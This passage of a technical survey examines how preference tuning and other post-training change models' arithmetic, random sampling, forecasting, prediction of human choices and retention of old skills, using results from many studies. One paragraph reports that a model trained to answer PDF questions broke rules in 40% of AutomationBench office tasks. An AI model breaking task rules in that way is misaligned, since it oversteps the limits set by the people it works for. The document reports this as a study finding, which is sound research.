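Plain DPO raised accuracy on both models, by 5.8 and 2.3 points, and LSC-DPO did about as well. This is strong evidence that training on general preferences doesn't necessarily damage arithmetic, at least for short word problems. Two answers to an open-ended request usually differ far more than two solutions to the same arithmetic problem, so training on general preferences may cause less displacement.

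The results for R-DPO and ORPO show that the effect depends heavily on the exact loss. R-DPO adds a penalty for length. It left the Llama model 9.6 points below its score after SFT alone, perhaps because the model wrote out less of its working, but the Qwen model gained 2 points. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single loss, left both models below their SFT scores, and the Qwen model lost 14.7 points.

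## Why tasks that need a spread of answers suffer

DPO hurt performance on mathematics when it moved probability away from correct answers. On other tasks, preference tuning can do harm even when it works as designed. To pick a random integer, play a guessing game or make an honest forecast, a model has to spread its probability over several answers in the right proportions, but the RLHF objective favors whichever answer scores highest.

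### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose someone asks a model for a random integer from 0 to 10, and before preference tuning it gives each of the eleven numbers the same probability, about 9%. Labelers like "7" slightly more than the others, so the reward model gives it an extra 0.2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means they choose 7 over another number only 55% of the time. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which gives

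$$\pi^{*}(7)=\frac{e^{0.2/\beta}}{e^{0.2/\beta}+10}.$$

With β = 0.1, the exponential is e², or about 7.4, and the probability of 7 rises to about 42%. With β = 0.05, it is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to about 85%, leaving each of the other numbers only 1.5%, even though the preference for 7 was barely stronger than a coin flip.

The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes the pull toward the highest-scoring answer. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the model draws outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If 7 earned 1.2 points and every other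 number earned 1, the model would say 7 10.7% of the time.

The same sharpening helps on an addition problem, as long as the reward favors the correct sum. One round of training can therefore improve a model's arithmetic while making its random choices less random. SFT can also create a bias. People tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number, and a model that imitates human text can learn to do the same.

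### Random integers

West and Potts tested each version of Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the four tuned versions came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. One used SFT only, one used DPO, and one used the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own release, which combined SFT, DPO and training on the best of several sampled answers.

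When asked for a single integer, Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. The tuned models were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model by the chi-squared statistic. The SFT version was the least biased of the four. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its smaller counterpart.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, did not solve the problem. West and Potts raised the temperature for each of the smaller tuned models until the model's next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less uniform than the base models', and much of the added randomness went into replies that were not valid integers.

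The results were more mixed when the models wrote lists of ten random integers. At 8 billion parameters, the base model's chi-squared value was 13.9 and the tuned models' values ranged from 52.3 to 129.1. At 70 billion, the three Tulu versions looked more uniform than the base model, with values between 18.3 and 22.9 compared with its 29.2.

The larger Tulu models evened out the totals by avoiding repeats rather than by drawing the numbers independently. A list of ten different numbers covers almost the whole range evenly, but a fair source produces such a list only about once in 650 attempts. Lists from a fair source most often contain three repeats, and so did the base model's. Lists from every tuned model most often contained none.

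### Guessing games

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played the move that beat the model's most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player who chose uniformly at random would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

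| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuning | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns. SFT alone lowered scores less than the recipes that added preferences, except in hide-and-seek at 8 billion parameters, where Meta's version beat the SFT model. In hide-and-seek, SFT still took 52 points off the smaller model's score and 45 off the larger one's, more than DPO then took off. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO caused the larger drop.

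The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and in some rounds Meta's larger model gave almost all the probability to one move. An ordinary opponent would have to discover these patterns by playing, so the scores overstate how much they would hurt the models in practice. All the models came from one family, and the base model sometimes needed slightly different instructions.

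A small poetry contest in the same study suggests how preferences can discourage variety. Human raters judged the base model's poems the most original on all four topics, but their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and not with originality (−0.08). Training on such judgments would reward pleasant poems even if they were predictable.

### Which training narrows the spread

The tests on Llama can't show whether any further training would have had the same effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) included a control for this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to sample from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin, using 200 separate calls for each. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed shares.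 A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of 0.30.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after RLVR | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, more pretraining | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

SFT and DPO each added about 0.09 to OLMo-2's error, and RLVR added 0.03. Each stage built on the one before, so the figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. Error can also rise without preference tuning. Mistral-7B's rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning that its makers describe as SFT without RLHF.

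Qwen2.5-Coder is the control because it started from the same base model but was trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text prediction. It sampled slightly better than the base, which is good evidence that further training alone does not ruin sampling. The damage seems to come from training a model to give answers, by imitation or by reward.

Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that tuning had made to the weights. For OLMo-2's SFT stage, the error was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 1.25 times as much. Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of its base, as Lin and colleagues did to reduce the alignment tax, should therefore restore some of the spread.

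After preference tuning, a model can still state a distribution that it fails to sample from. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, had an average error of about 0.5 when asked to draw samples, but only 0.03 when asked to state the probabilities. On some targets, it gave its top answer about a million times the probability of the next. Turning that ratio into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

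Reasoning models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a uniform random digit with reasoning switched off and read the probability of each digit directly. Qwen3-8B gave its most likely digit a probability of 66%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter thinking model gave its most likely digit 69%, compared with 14% for its base model. With reasoning on, the models often described the target distribution correctly but still failed to sample from it.

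*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of distributions, some of which a model has to work out from a program or a story. A model's score is the percentage of problems on which a statistical test fails to distinguish 100 of the model's answers from the true distribution. Three small base models scored 16.6, 11.3 and 17.8, and their instruction-tuned versions scored 13.3, 2.8 and 16.6. The paper's text describes these differences as gains from tuning, but its other results confirm that the base models scored higher. The loss was 8.5 points for the second pair, but only 3.3 and 1.2 points for the other two.

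Reasoning before answering raised the scores of four larger models by 0 to 3.5 points. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, mentioned a wide range of candidate numbers in its reasoning but nearly always gave the same final answer.

### Forecasting from raw numbers

A forecast also needs a spread of answers, because the future value of a noisy series is uncertain. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue a series written as a string of digits. They drew about 20 continuations and treated them as a sample of possible futures. With GPT-3 or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model, their method, LLMTime, matched or beat many specialized forecasting models without any training on the series.

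They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz,$$

where y is the value that actually occurred and F(z) is the share of sampled forecasts at or below z. The indicator **1**[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A forecast that gives each value half the probability scores 2.5 whichever occurs. A forecast that always says 10 scores 0 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 5. A model that has lost its spread therefore pays for it.

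GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3 on this measure, although it was much better at most other tasks. Gruver and colleagues suspected RLHF, which had worsened GPT-4's calibration on exam questions. But the two models also split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-3's tokenizer could break 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so the team put spaces between the digits to give each one its own token. They couldn't easily do the same for GPT-4. Because the number formats and the base models both differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

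LLaMA-2 provides a better test because Meta released a base and a chat version at each size, and both versions process numbers one digit at a time. The chat versions typically forecast worse, often by a wide margin. However, they were trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Part of the gap may also come from the prompt, since a bare string of digits is better suited to a model trained to continue text than to one trained to answer messages.

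### Predicting what people choose

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted human decisions. The test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as one in which two players bargain over a sum of money that loses value each round. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the game so far and read the probabilities it assigned to the person's possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They then compared the two models in each pair by how well their probabilities correlated with the actual choices.

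The table counts the wins. It excludes pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the possible choices, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly. Matrix games are two-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs set out in a grid.

| Task | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
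| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, but tuned models won when people made a single decision. The same reversal occurred within games. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 to 32, and from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a gap between how people should act and how they do act. Tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In one-shot games, people's choices also correlated fairly well with the equilibrium (0.62). Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favors, behavior that labelers may be less likely to reward in a chatbot's answers.

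The tuned models must have changed which choices they expected in which situations, as well as sharpening their predictions. A correlation stays the same if every prediction becomes more extreme in the same proportion, so sharpening alone need not lower it much.

The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Base models still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or the tuned model's chat format. The exact ratio deserves less weight, because many of the pairs are closely related. Qwen models alone account for 97 of the 235 comparisons.

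The tuned models' wins on lotteries and one-shot games are evidence against a general loss of ability, as Shapira and colleagues argue. These wins don't rule out a narrower loss, for example in following a long history of moves. The study also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT, since most of the tuned models had received both.

### An exact reference for inference

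*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) introduces F-ICL, a test whose target probabilities can be calculated exactly. A model is given examples of what a hidden program does and has to predict what the program will do next. The programs are written in F, a language with five instructions that move along a tape of bits, flip a bit or form a loop. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and recorded their behavior, giving shorter programs more weight.

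To make the ideal prediction, the computer discards every program that disagrees with the examples and adds up the weights of the rest. The probability of output s for a new input x, given the examples E, is

$$P(s\mid x,E)=\frac{\sum_{b\ \text{fits}\ E,\ b(x)=s}w(b)}{\sum_{b\ \text{fits}\ E}w(b)}.$$

Here b is a behavior, a full list of the output for each input, and w(b) is the total weight of the programs that behave that way. Suppose two programs, with weights of 1/32 and 1/128, fit the examples but predict different outputs. The ideal predictor gives the first program's output a probability of 80% and the second's 20%. By Bayes' theorem, no predictor does better on average if the hidden programs are drawn with these weights.

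A model's score is 1 if its probabilities match the ideal ones and 0 if they are as wrong as possible. A model that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability scores 0.5. The table gives scores for the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two model families. It also counts reversals, in which a model that had solved a task got it wrong after seeing another valid example.

| Model and measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
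|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, score | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, score | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B, reversals | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reversals | 35 | 60 | 69 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score in both families, although accuracy held steady. Reasoning training lowered it a little further in one family and raised it slightly in the other.

The scores are weak evidence of worse inference. The models were never told which language the programs used or how each program was weighted, so a model could infer well and still differ from the reference. The ranking of models also depended almost entirely on the probability they gave to the output ending. Before the first symbol, when the output could not end, the typical model gave "end" a probability of 0.44. Ozelim and Zenil suggest that this may come from chat training, where messages have to end, but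 they didn't test this.

The reversals are more convincing because they depend only on whether answers are right. The ideal predictor also reversed some correct answers, but only within the first two examples, and it always recovered. The tuned models reversed correct answers far more often than their base models did, which suggests that they kept using a correct rule less reliably. Two model families are too few to show that this is a general effect of tuning.

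### What a random number generator can fix

A model with a code tool can call a random number generator. West and Potts say that such tools limit the direct importance of their integer test. Code tools help with many algorithmic tasks, and they fully solve the problem of drawing from a stated distribution if the model uses them.

Calls to a random number generator would also fix some failures with practical consequences. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never inspected one of the four, so an attacker who noticed would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard that picked servers evenly. Strong models don't always need code, since they can turn a random number in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling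 in Large Language Models* describes a prompt that has the model write a random string and convert it into a choice, but warns that the conversion is hard to check.

The model or the developer has to identify when a task calls for randomness. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write multiple-choice questions, the models made C the correct answer too often. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* found similar biases even when the prompt specified a uniform spread, and found that models missed demographic quotas when writing synthetic data. A developer can shuffle the answer positions afterwards, but it is harder to add missing demographic groups to the data.

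A generator also needs the probabilities as input, and in many tasks those are what the user wants to know. For example, it can't determine whether a buyer has a 30% or 70% chance of accepting an offer. Asking the model to state the probabilities helps. On 100 opinion-survey questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, and the results differed from the real distribution by 0.46 on average. When they asked it to estimate the distribution directly, the error fell to 0.22. A generator could then draw from that estimate, but its draws would have the same error.

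A code tool can do more for forecasts from raw numbers, because the model can apply a statistical method to the series. It helps least when the answers are long and open-ended. Nobody can list every possible poem, or every course a negotiation might take, and assign each a probability, so the variety has to come from the model's own probabilities.

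## Forgetting that any further training can cause

Training a neural network on one task can make it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the 1980s. A model may therefore get worse at mathematics after preference tuning just because it trained on something else, whatever the goal of that training. Not all further training causes such losses, since Qwen2.5-Coder sampled slightly better than its base model after trillions more tokens of text prediction. The weaker claim that many kinds of narrow training do damage is much harder to dismiss.

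### Program specifications and contest mathematics

Two Qwen models lost well over half of their AIME scores after training that involved no human preferences. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) taught the models to write program specifications, which state what a program must do in a formal language that a computer can check. They used SFT on 18,000 to 20,000 examples, then reinforcement learning (RL) on 13,637 tasks, with automatic tests and language-model judges scoring the work. The table gives pass@1 in percent on tests outside the training, for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B before this training, after SFT and after RL. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test Python programming.

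| Test | 9B, before | 9B, after SFT | 9B, after RL | 27B, before | 27B, after SFT | 27B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 25.6 | 52.2 | 84.1 | 31.0 | 69.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80.2 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 84.5 | 62.9 | 74.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 86.6 | 63.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| MBPP+ | 65.3 | 59.9 | 70.8 | 80.4 | 71.1 | 78.9 |

SFT lowered every score. The AIME losses of 36.7 and 53.1 points amount to about 11 and 16 of the 30 problems, and the team averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so chance can't explain them. Both losses are larger than the 26.7 points that s1.1-32B lost on the AIME when Huang and colleagues trained it on stock refusals. The models and data differ, but a large loss after safety training doesn't prove that the safety content caused it. Most of the small AIME drop in Qwen3-32B also came from an SFT stage without preference rewards.

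The style of the examples may have mattered more than their subject. About two-thirds of them came from a pipeline that used other companies' models, and the team had condensed the long reasoning in them into short traces. A model that learns to reason briefly about specifications may do the same on contest problems. Both models averaged about 3,600 tokens per specification after SFT, although the larger one had averaged 13,400 before it. The larger model also lost nearly all its lead on AIME and GPQA, as expected if both had picked up the same short style. But Wang and colleagues don't report how long the models reasoned on AIME problems and had no control group trained on longer reasoning.

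Reinforcement learning then recovered 72% of the AIME loss in both models, even though it trained them only on specifications and programs. Such tasks are unlikely to have taught the larger model 38 points' worth of contest mathematics from scratch, so much of the skill probably survived SFT. The remaining losses of 10.1 and 14.8 points are still several times larger than Qwen3-32B's.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

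In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, while in SFT it usually trains on answers from another source. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this difference explains why reinforcement learning tends to preserve old skills. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For mathematics, the SFT examples were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning used the same prompts, rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

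They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that the comparison wouldn't favor whichever method happened to be better tuned. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between the new skill and six benchmarks of older skills, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the larger models kept their older skills no better than the smaller ones.

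Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model had moved on the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{new}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where π₀ is the model before training and π the model afterwards. The penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's answers, but this measure averages over the original model's. A developer can calculate it without knowing which old skills are at risk.

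A task with several right answers shows why reinforcement learning and SFT can change a model by different amounts. Suppose a network is given a picture of an even digit, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. At first it outputs "2" 30% of the time, "4" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of each right answer in proportion to its initial probability, so the network ends up outputting "2" 75% of the time and "4" 25% of the time. After SFT on examples that always answer "4", it outputs "4" every time. Both trained networks are always correct, but the KL divergence from the trained network to the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, after SFT.

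Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for an idealized model, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting point. They measure closeness by KL divergence in the direction used in this example, which is the opposite of the direction in their formula for forgetting. The difference is probably minor, because both directions predicted forgetting well in their experiments with a small network.

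That network had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The team trained it further on a task like the one in the example and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

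A further test on the small network supports the idea that moving a network less during training causes it to forget less. When the team calculated which correct labels would move the network the least and used them for SFT, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning itself. The choice of target answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm. This agrees with the safety experiments by Xie and colleagues, in which s1.1-7B kept much more of its reasoning ability when it trained on examples rewritten in its own words.

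The most relevant result for preference tuning comes from SimPO, which is related to DPO and also trains on pairs of answers written in advance. On the chemistry task, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers caused as little forgetting as the standard form, so learning from mistakes did not protect the old skills. The SimPO pairs contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones, so human preferences can't have caused the forgetting. Similar losses after DPO may come from training on text that the model would not have written.

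The theory doesn't explain the recovery in the specification experiment. SFT had already damaged the models before reinforcement learning began, so a method that stays close to its starting point should have preserved the damage. Perhaps the rewards revived habits, such as checking work, that help with both programming and mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger KL shift on one task disrupts others, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

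### What reinforcement learning can still cost

RLVR can also make a model forget. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared public reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images, with the models those versions came from. The reasoning versions generally did worse on tests of perception and robustness. One image model from another family, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, stayed close to its earlier version, which may be because its makers had combined several kinds of reward.

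Phan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for mathematics alone. Its perception score dropped by 7%, and it fell behind the original model after about 100 training steps. They point out that a KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent such losses, as the InstructGPT team also found.

Their remedy, RECAP, mixes examples of other skills into the training and adjusts how much each objective counts. For each of K objectives, the program compares the average loss in two successive periods and measures how much the loss fluctuates. It adds the two measures into a score s_k and gives the objective the weight

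$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/T}}.$$

The method gives an objective more weight while it is still improving or unstable, and less once it has leveled off. With it, the model's perception score ended 2% above the original instead of below it. But at the default setting of T = 5, raising an objective's score by a full point increases its weight relative to the others by only 22%, so most of the benefit may come from the added examples, which gave the model extra practice at perception.

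These results show that rewarding correct answers can damage skills that the training leaves out. The training here was in mathematics and the skill lost was vision, so the results don't show that RLVR harms calculation.

A much larger model showed little damage of this kind. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model on five datasets, one at a time. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA, without SFT or a KL penalty. On the 12 main benchmarks, the models gained 4.5 to 13.8 points in the fields they had trained in.

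On other tests, scores mostly stayed flat. The version trained on software tasks went from 73.3% to 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the version trained on charts went from 66.18% to 65.90% on a test of reasoning about text in images. Both changes are well within the margin of error. These results are consistent with reinforcement learning causing little forgetting, but the study also used LoRA, which limits how much a model can change, so either or both could explain the flat scores. Most of the tests were also close to what the models had trained on, so they provide little evidence about more distant skills such as competition mathematics.

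A clearer side effect appeared on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks. The version trained to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 points on this test, which it had not trained for, but it broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7% before. The version trained on office software broke rules in 32.5% of tasks, down from 37.3%. Its training had penalized forbidden changes, while the document training had rewarded only good answers. An overall gain can therefore hide a loss in carefulness, which matters in any exact procedure.

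### Selecting preference pairs

If preference tuning causes losses partly through forgetting, training on fewer or better-chosen pairs should reduce those losses. Kim and colleagues tested this on the harmlessness comparisons that had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on general benchmarks by 5.42 points. They ran DPO again on 5% of the data, chosen either at random or by their method, BALIGN. The alignment gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

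| Training data | Llama, points lost | Llama, alignment gain | Qwen, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, random selection removed four-fifths of the loss and kept four-fifths of the alignment gain. Careful selection reduced the loss by only another 0.15 points, but it improved alignment considerably. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random selection removed about half of the loss and BALIGN removed nearly all of it. Kim and colleagues tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the general benchmarks, which gave it an advantage over random selection.

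BALIGN avoids pairs in which the original model already strongly favors one answer, pairs of very different length, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of the general benchmarks. To test each criterion, the team sorted the preference data into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama model on each. Training on the group with the weakest initial preferences lowered scores by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 for the group with the strongest. The drop was 0.38 points for the group with the smallest differences in length and 2.19 for the group with the largest. Similarity of vocabulary had no consistent effect on the drop, although the model learned less about the preferences from the most similar pairs.

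The size of the loss depends on what the examples train the model to change. Neither preference tuning as such nor the amount of training can fully determine it, because the same DPO method, applied to five equally large groups of the same kind of data, produced losses from almost nothing to several points. Pairs that the model already ranks strongly caused the largest loss and the smallest alignment gain, 1.75 points compared with 3.33 for the least harmful group. All of these runs used preferences, so they can't show whether equally long training on neutral text would have done the same damage.

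Losses also vary between skills in the same model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a form of DPO that adjusts for answer length and includes an SFT term. It reports that information extraction stayed within 5 points of its earlier score, a task with structured JSON output lost little, and a routing task degraded severely. Some routing failures were badly formatted answers, which appeared only during part of the training, but content errors kept rising as the preference margin grew. The preferences were artificial and easy to tell apart, so the result may not carry over to human judgments.

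### The tax as an angle

A geometric theory tries to predict which skills will suffer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes a model's internal state at one layer as a point in a space with d dimensions. Making the model safer moves this point in a safety direction, given by a vector v of length one. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest, and together these directions span a capability subspace C. If P_C v is the projection of v onto C, the tax rate is

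$$\tau=\lVert P_C v\rVert^2.$$

When a single capability lies at an angle α to the safety direction, the rate τ equals cos²α. At 90 degrees the rate is 0, so training can improve safety without affecting the capability. At 60 degrees it is 0.25.

A rate of 0.25 doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its skill. Suppose training can move the internal state by a distance of at most B. The greatest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1−τ), which at 60 degrees is about 87% of the gain available without that restriction. The full trade-off between a change in safety, Δ_S, and a change in capability, Δ_C, is

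$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

With B = 1 and an angle of 60 degrees, the largest possible safety gain is 1, and it comes with a capability gain of 0.5. At 120 degrees, the same safety gain comes with a capability loss of 0.5. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the projection removes its sign. The rate therefore measures how closely the two goals are linked, but not whether improving one helps or hurts the other. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a capability loss, but by the equation this is true only at 180 degrees. At 0 degrees, safety and capability rise together.

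The theory also divides the tax into a part that shrinks as models get larger and a part that doesn't. Unrelated skills may overlap only because a model represents many of them in a limited space. If their directions are random, m′ unrelated capabilities add about m′/d to the tax rate, so 100 of them in a space of 4,000 dimensions add 0.025. The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. A developer could separate the two parts by measuring the tax in models of increasing size to see whether it keeps shrinking.

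The theory rests on strong assumptions:

- The model represents safety and each capability as straight-line directions.
- Training makes only small changes, so those directions stay fixed.
- One average shift stands in for the different shifts that different inputs cause.
- In its basic form, the KL penalty resists movement equally in every direction.

The third assumption is a particular problem for long calculations, where a rare error on one step can ruin the result. Young reports no experiments and doesn't count the theory's fit with earlier findings as evidence, because many other models of a trade-off would fit them too.

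Several practical methods fit the same picture. Sun and colleagues apply a similar projection to gradients. Averaging the weights from before and after alignment follows a straight line inside Young's curved boundary. This averaging recovered much of the lost calibration in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026). However, the equations are not specific to safety. If v is the direction for writing program specifications, they describe ordinary forgetting. The theory can therefore describe a loss after alignment without showing that the loss is specific to alignment.

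### Inside models tuned by six algorithms

Researchers can also look for direct signs of damage inside tuned models. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-tuning algorithms to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of the UltraFeedback preference data. They used PPO, DPO, SimPO and ORPO, as well as GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, and KTO, which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad.

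The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the preferred answer in a pair from a model's internal activity. The probes worked better after KTO and GRPO, about as well as before after PPO and SimPO, and worse after DPO and ORPO in the Llama and Qwen models. The researchers then compared individual features, or recurring patterns of activity, between the original and tuned models. DPO had changed the direction of features that both versions shared, while ORPO had weakened features related to preferences.

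These groups don't match the division in *RL's Razor*. PPO and GRPO normally train on a model's own answers, and the other four algorithms train on answers written in advance, yet KTO had an effect similar to GRPO's, and SimPO had one similar to PPO's. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A probe for preferences shows how easily a classifier can read them from the model's activity, and they could become harder to read without the model forgetting anything else.

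The team's behavioral scores support this caution. The table gives scores on the mathematics questions in MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model graded out of 10.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.30 | 8.25 | 8.45 |
| PPO | 7.55 | 7.75 | 8.75 |
| GRPO | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.55 |
| KTO | 7.20 | 7.80 | 8.90 |
| SimPO | 7.20 | 8.65 | 8.00 |
| DPO | 7.10 | 8.60 | 8.85 |
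| ORPO | 6.85 | 2.75 | 6.55 |

DPO made preferences harder to read inside the Llama and Qwen models, but their mathematics scores rose slightly. ORPO caused by far the largest losses. In the Llama model it also lowered the scores for writing, role-play and every other subject, which suggests that the training broke the model generally. Sinha and colleagues trained only small LoRA corrections, started from models their makers had already post-trained, and used very few mathematics questions. They also had no control trained on neutral text, so they can show that preference algorithms differ from one another, but can't tell how much of any change comes from preferences.

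## What comparisons of released models show on algorithmic tasks

Public test suites cover many more models than researchers can afford to train themselves, and some suites test exact procedures directly. But testers have to use models as released, so related models usually differ in more than one kind of training. The scores also depend on whether the scoring program can parse the answers.

### How BeyondBench makes and checks problems

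*BeyondBench* divides its 44 tasks into three suites. The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as adding, sorting or counting the numbers in a list. The medium suite has five families of number-sequence problems, including Fibonacci-like and prime sequences. The hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and N-Queens, in which the model places N queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another.

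A program generates each problem from a few settings and a random seed. For an arithmetic task, it might draw a list of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so even a model trained on a trillion of them would have less than a one in a thousand chance of having seen a newly generated one.

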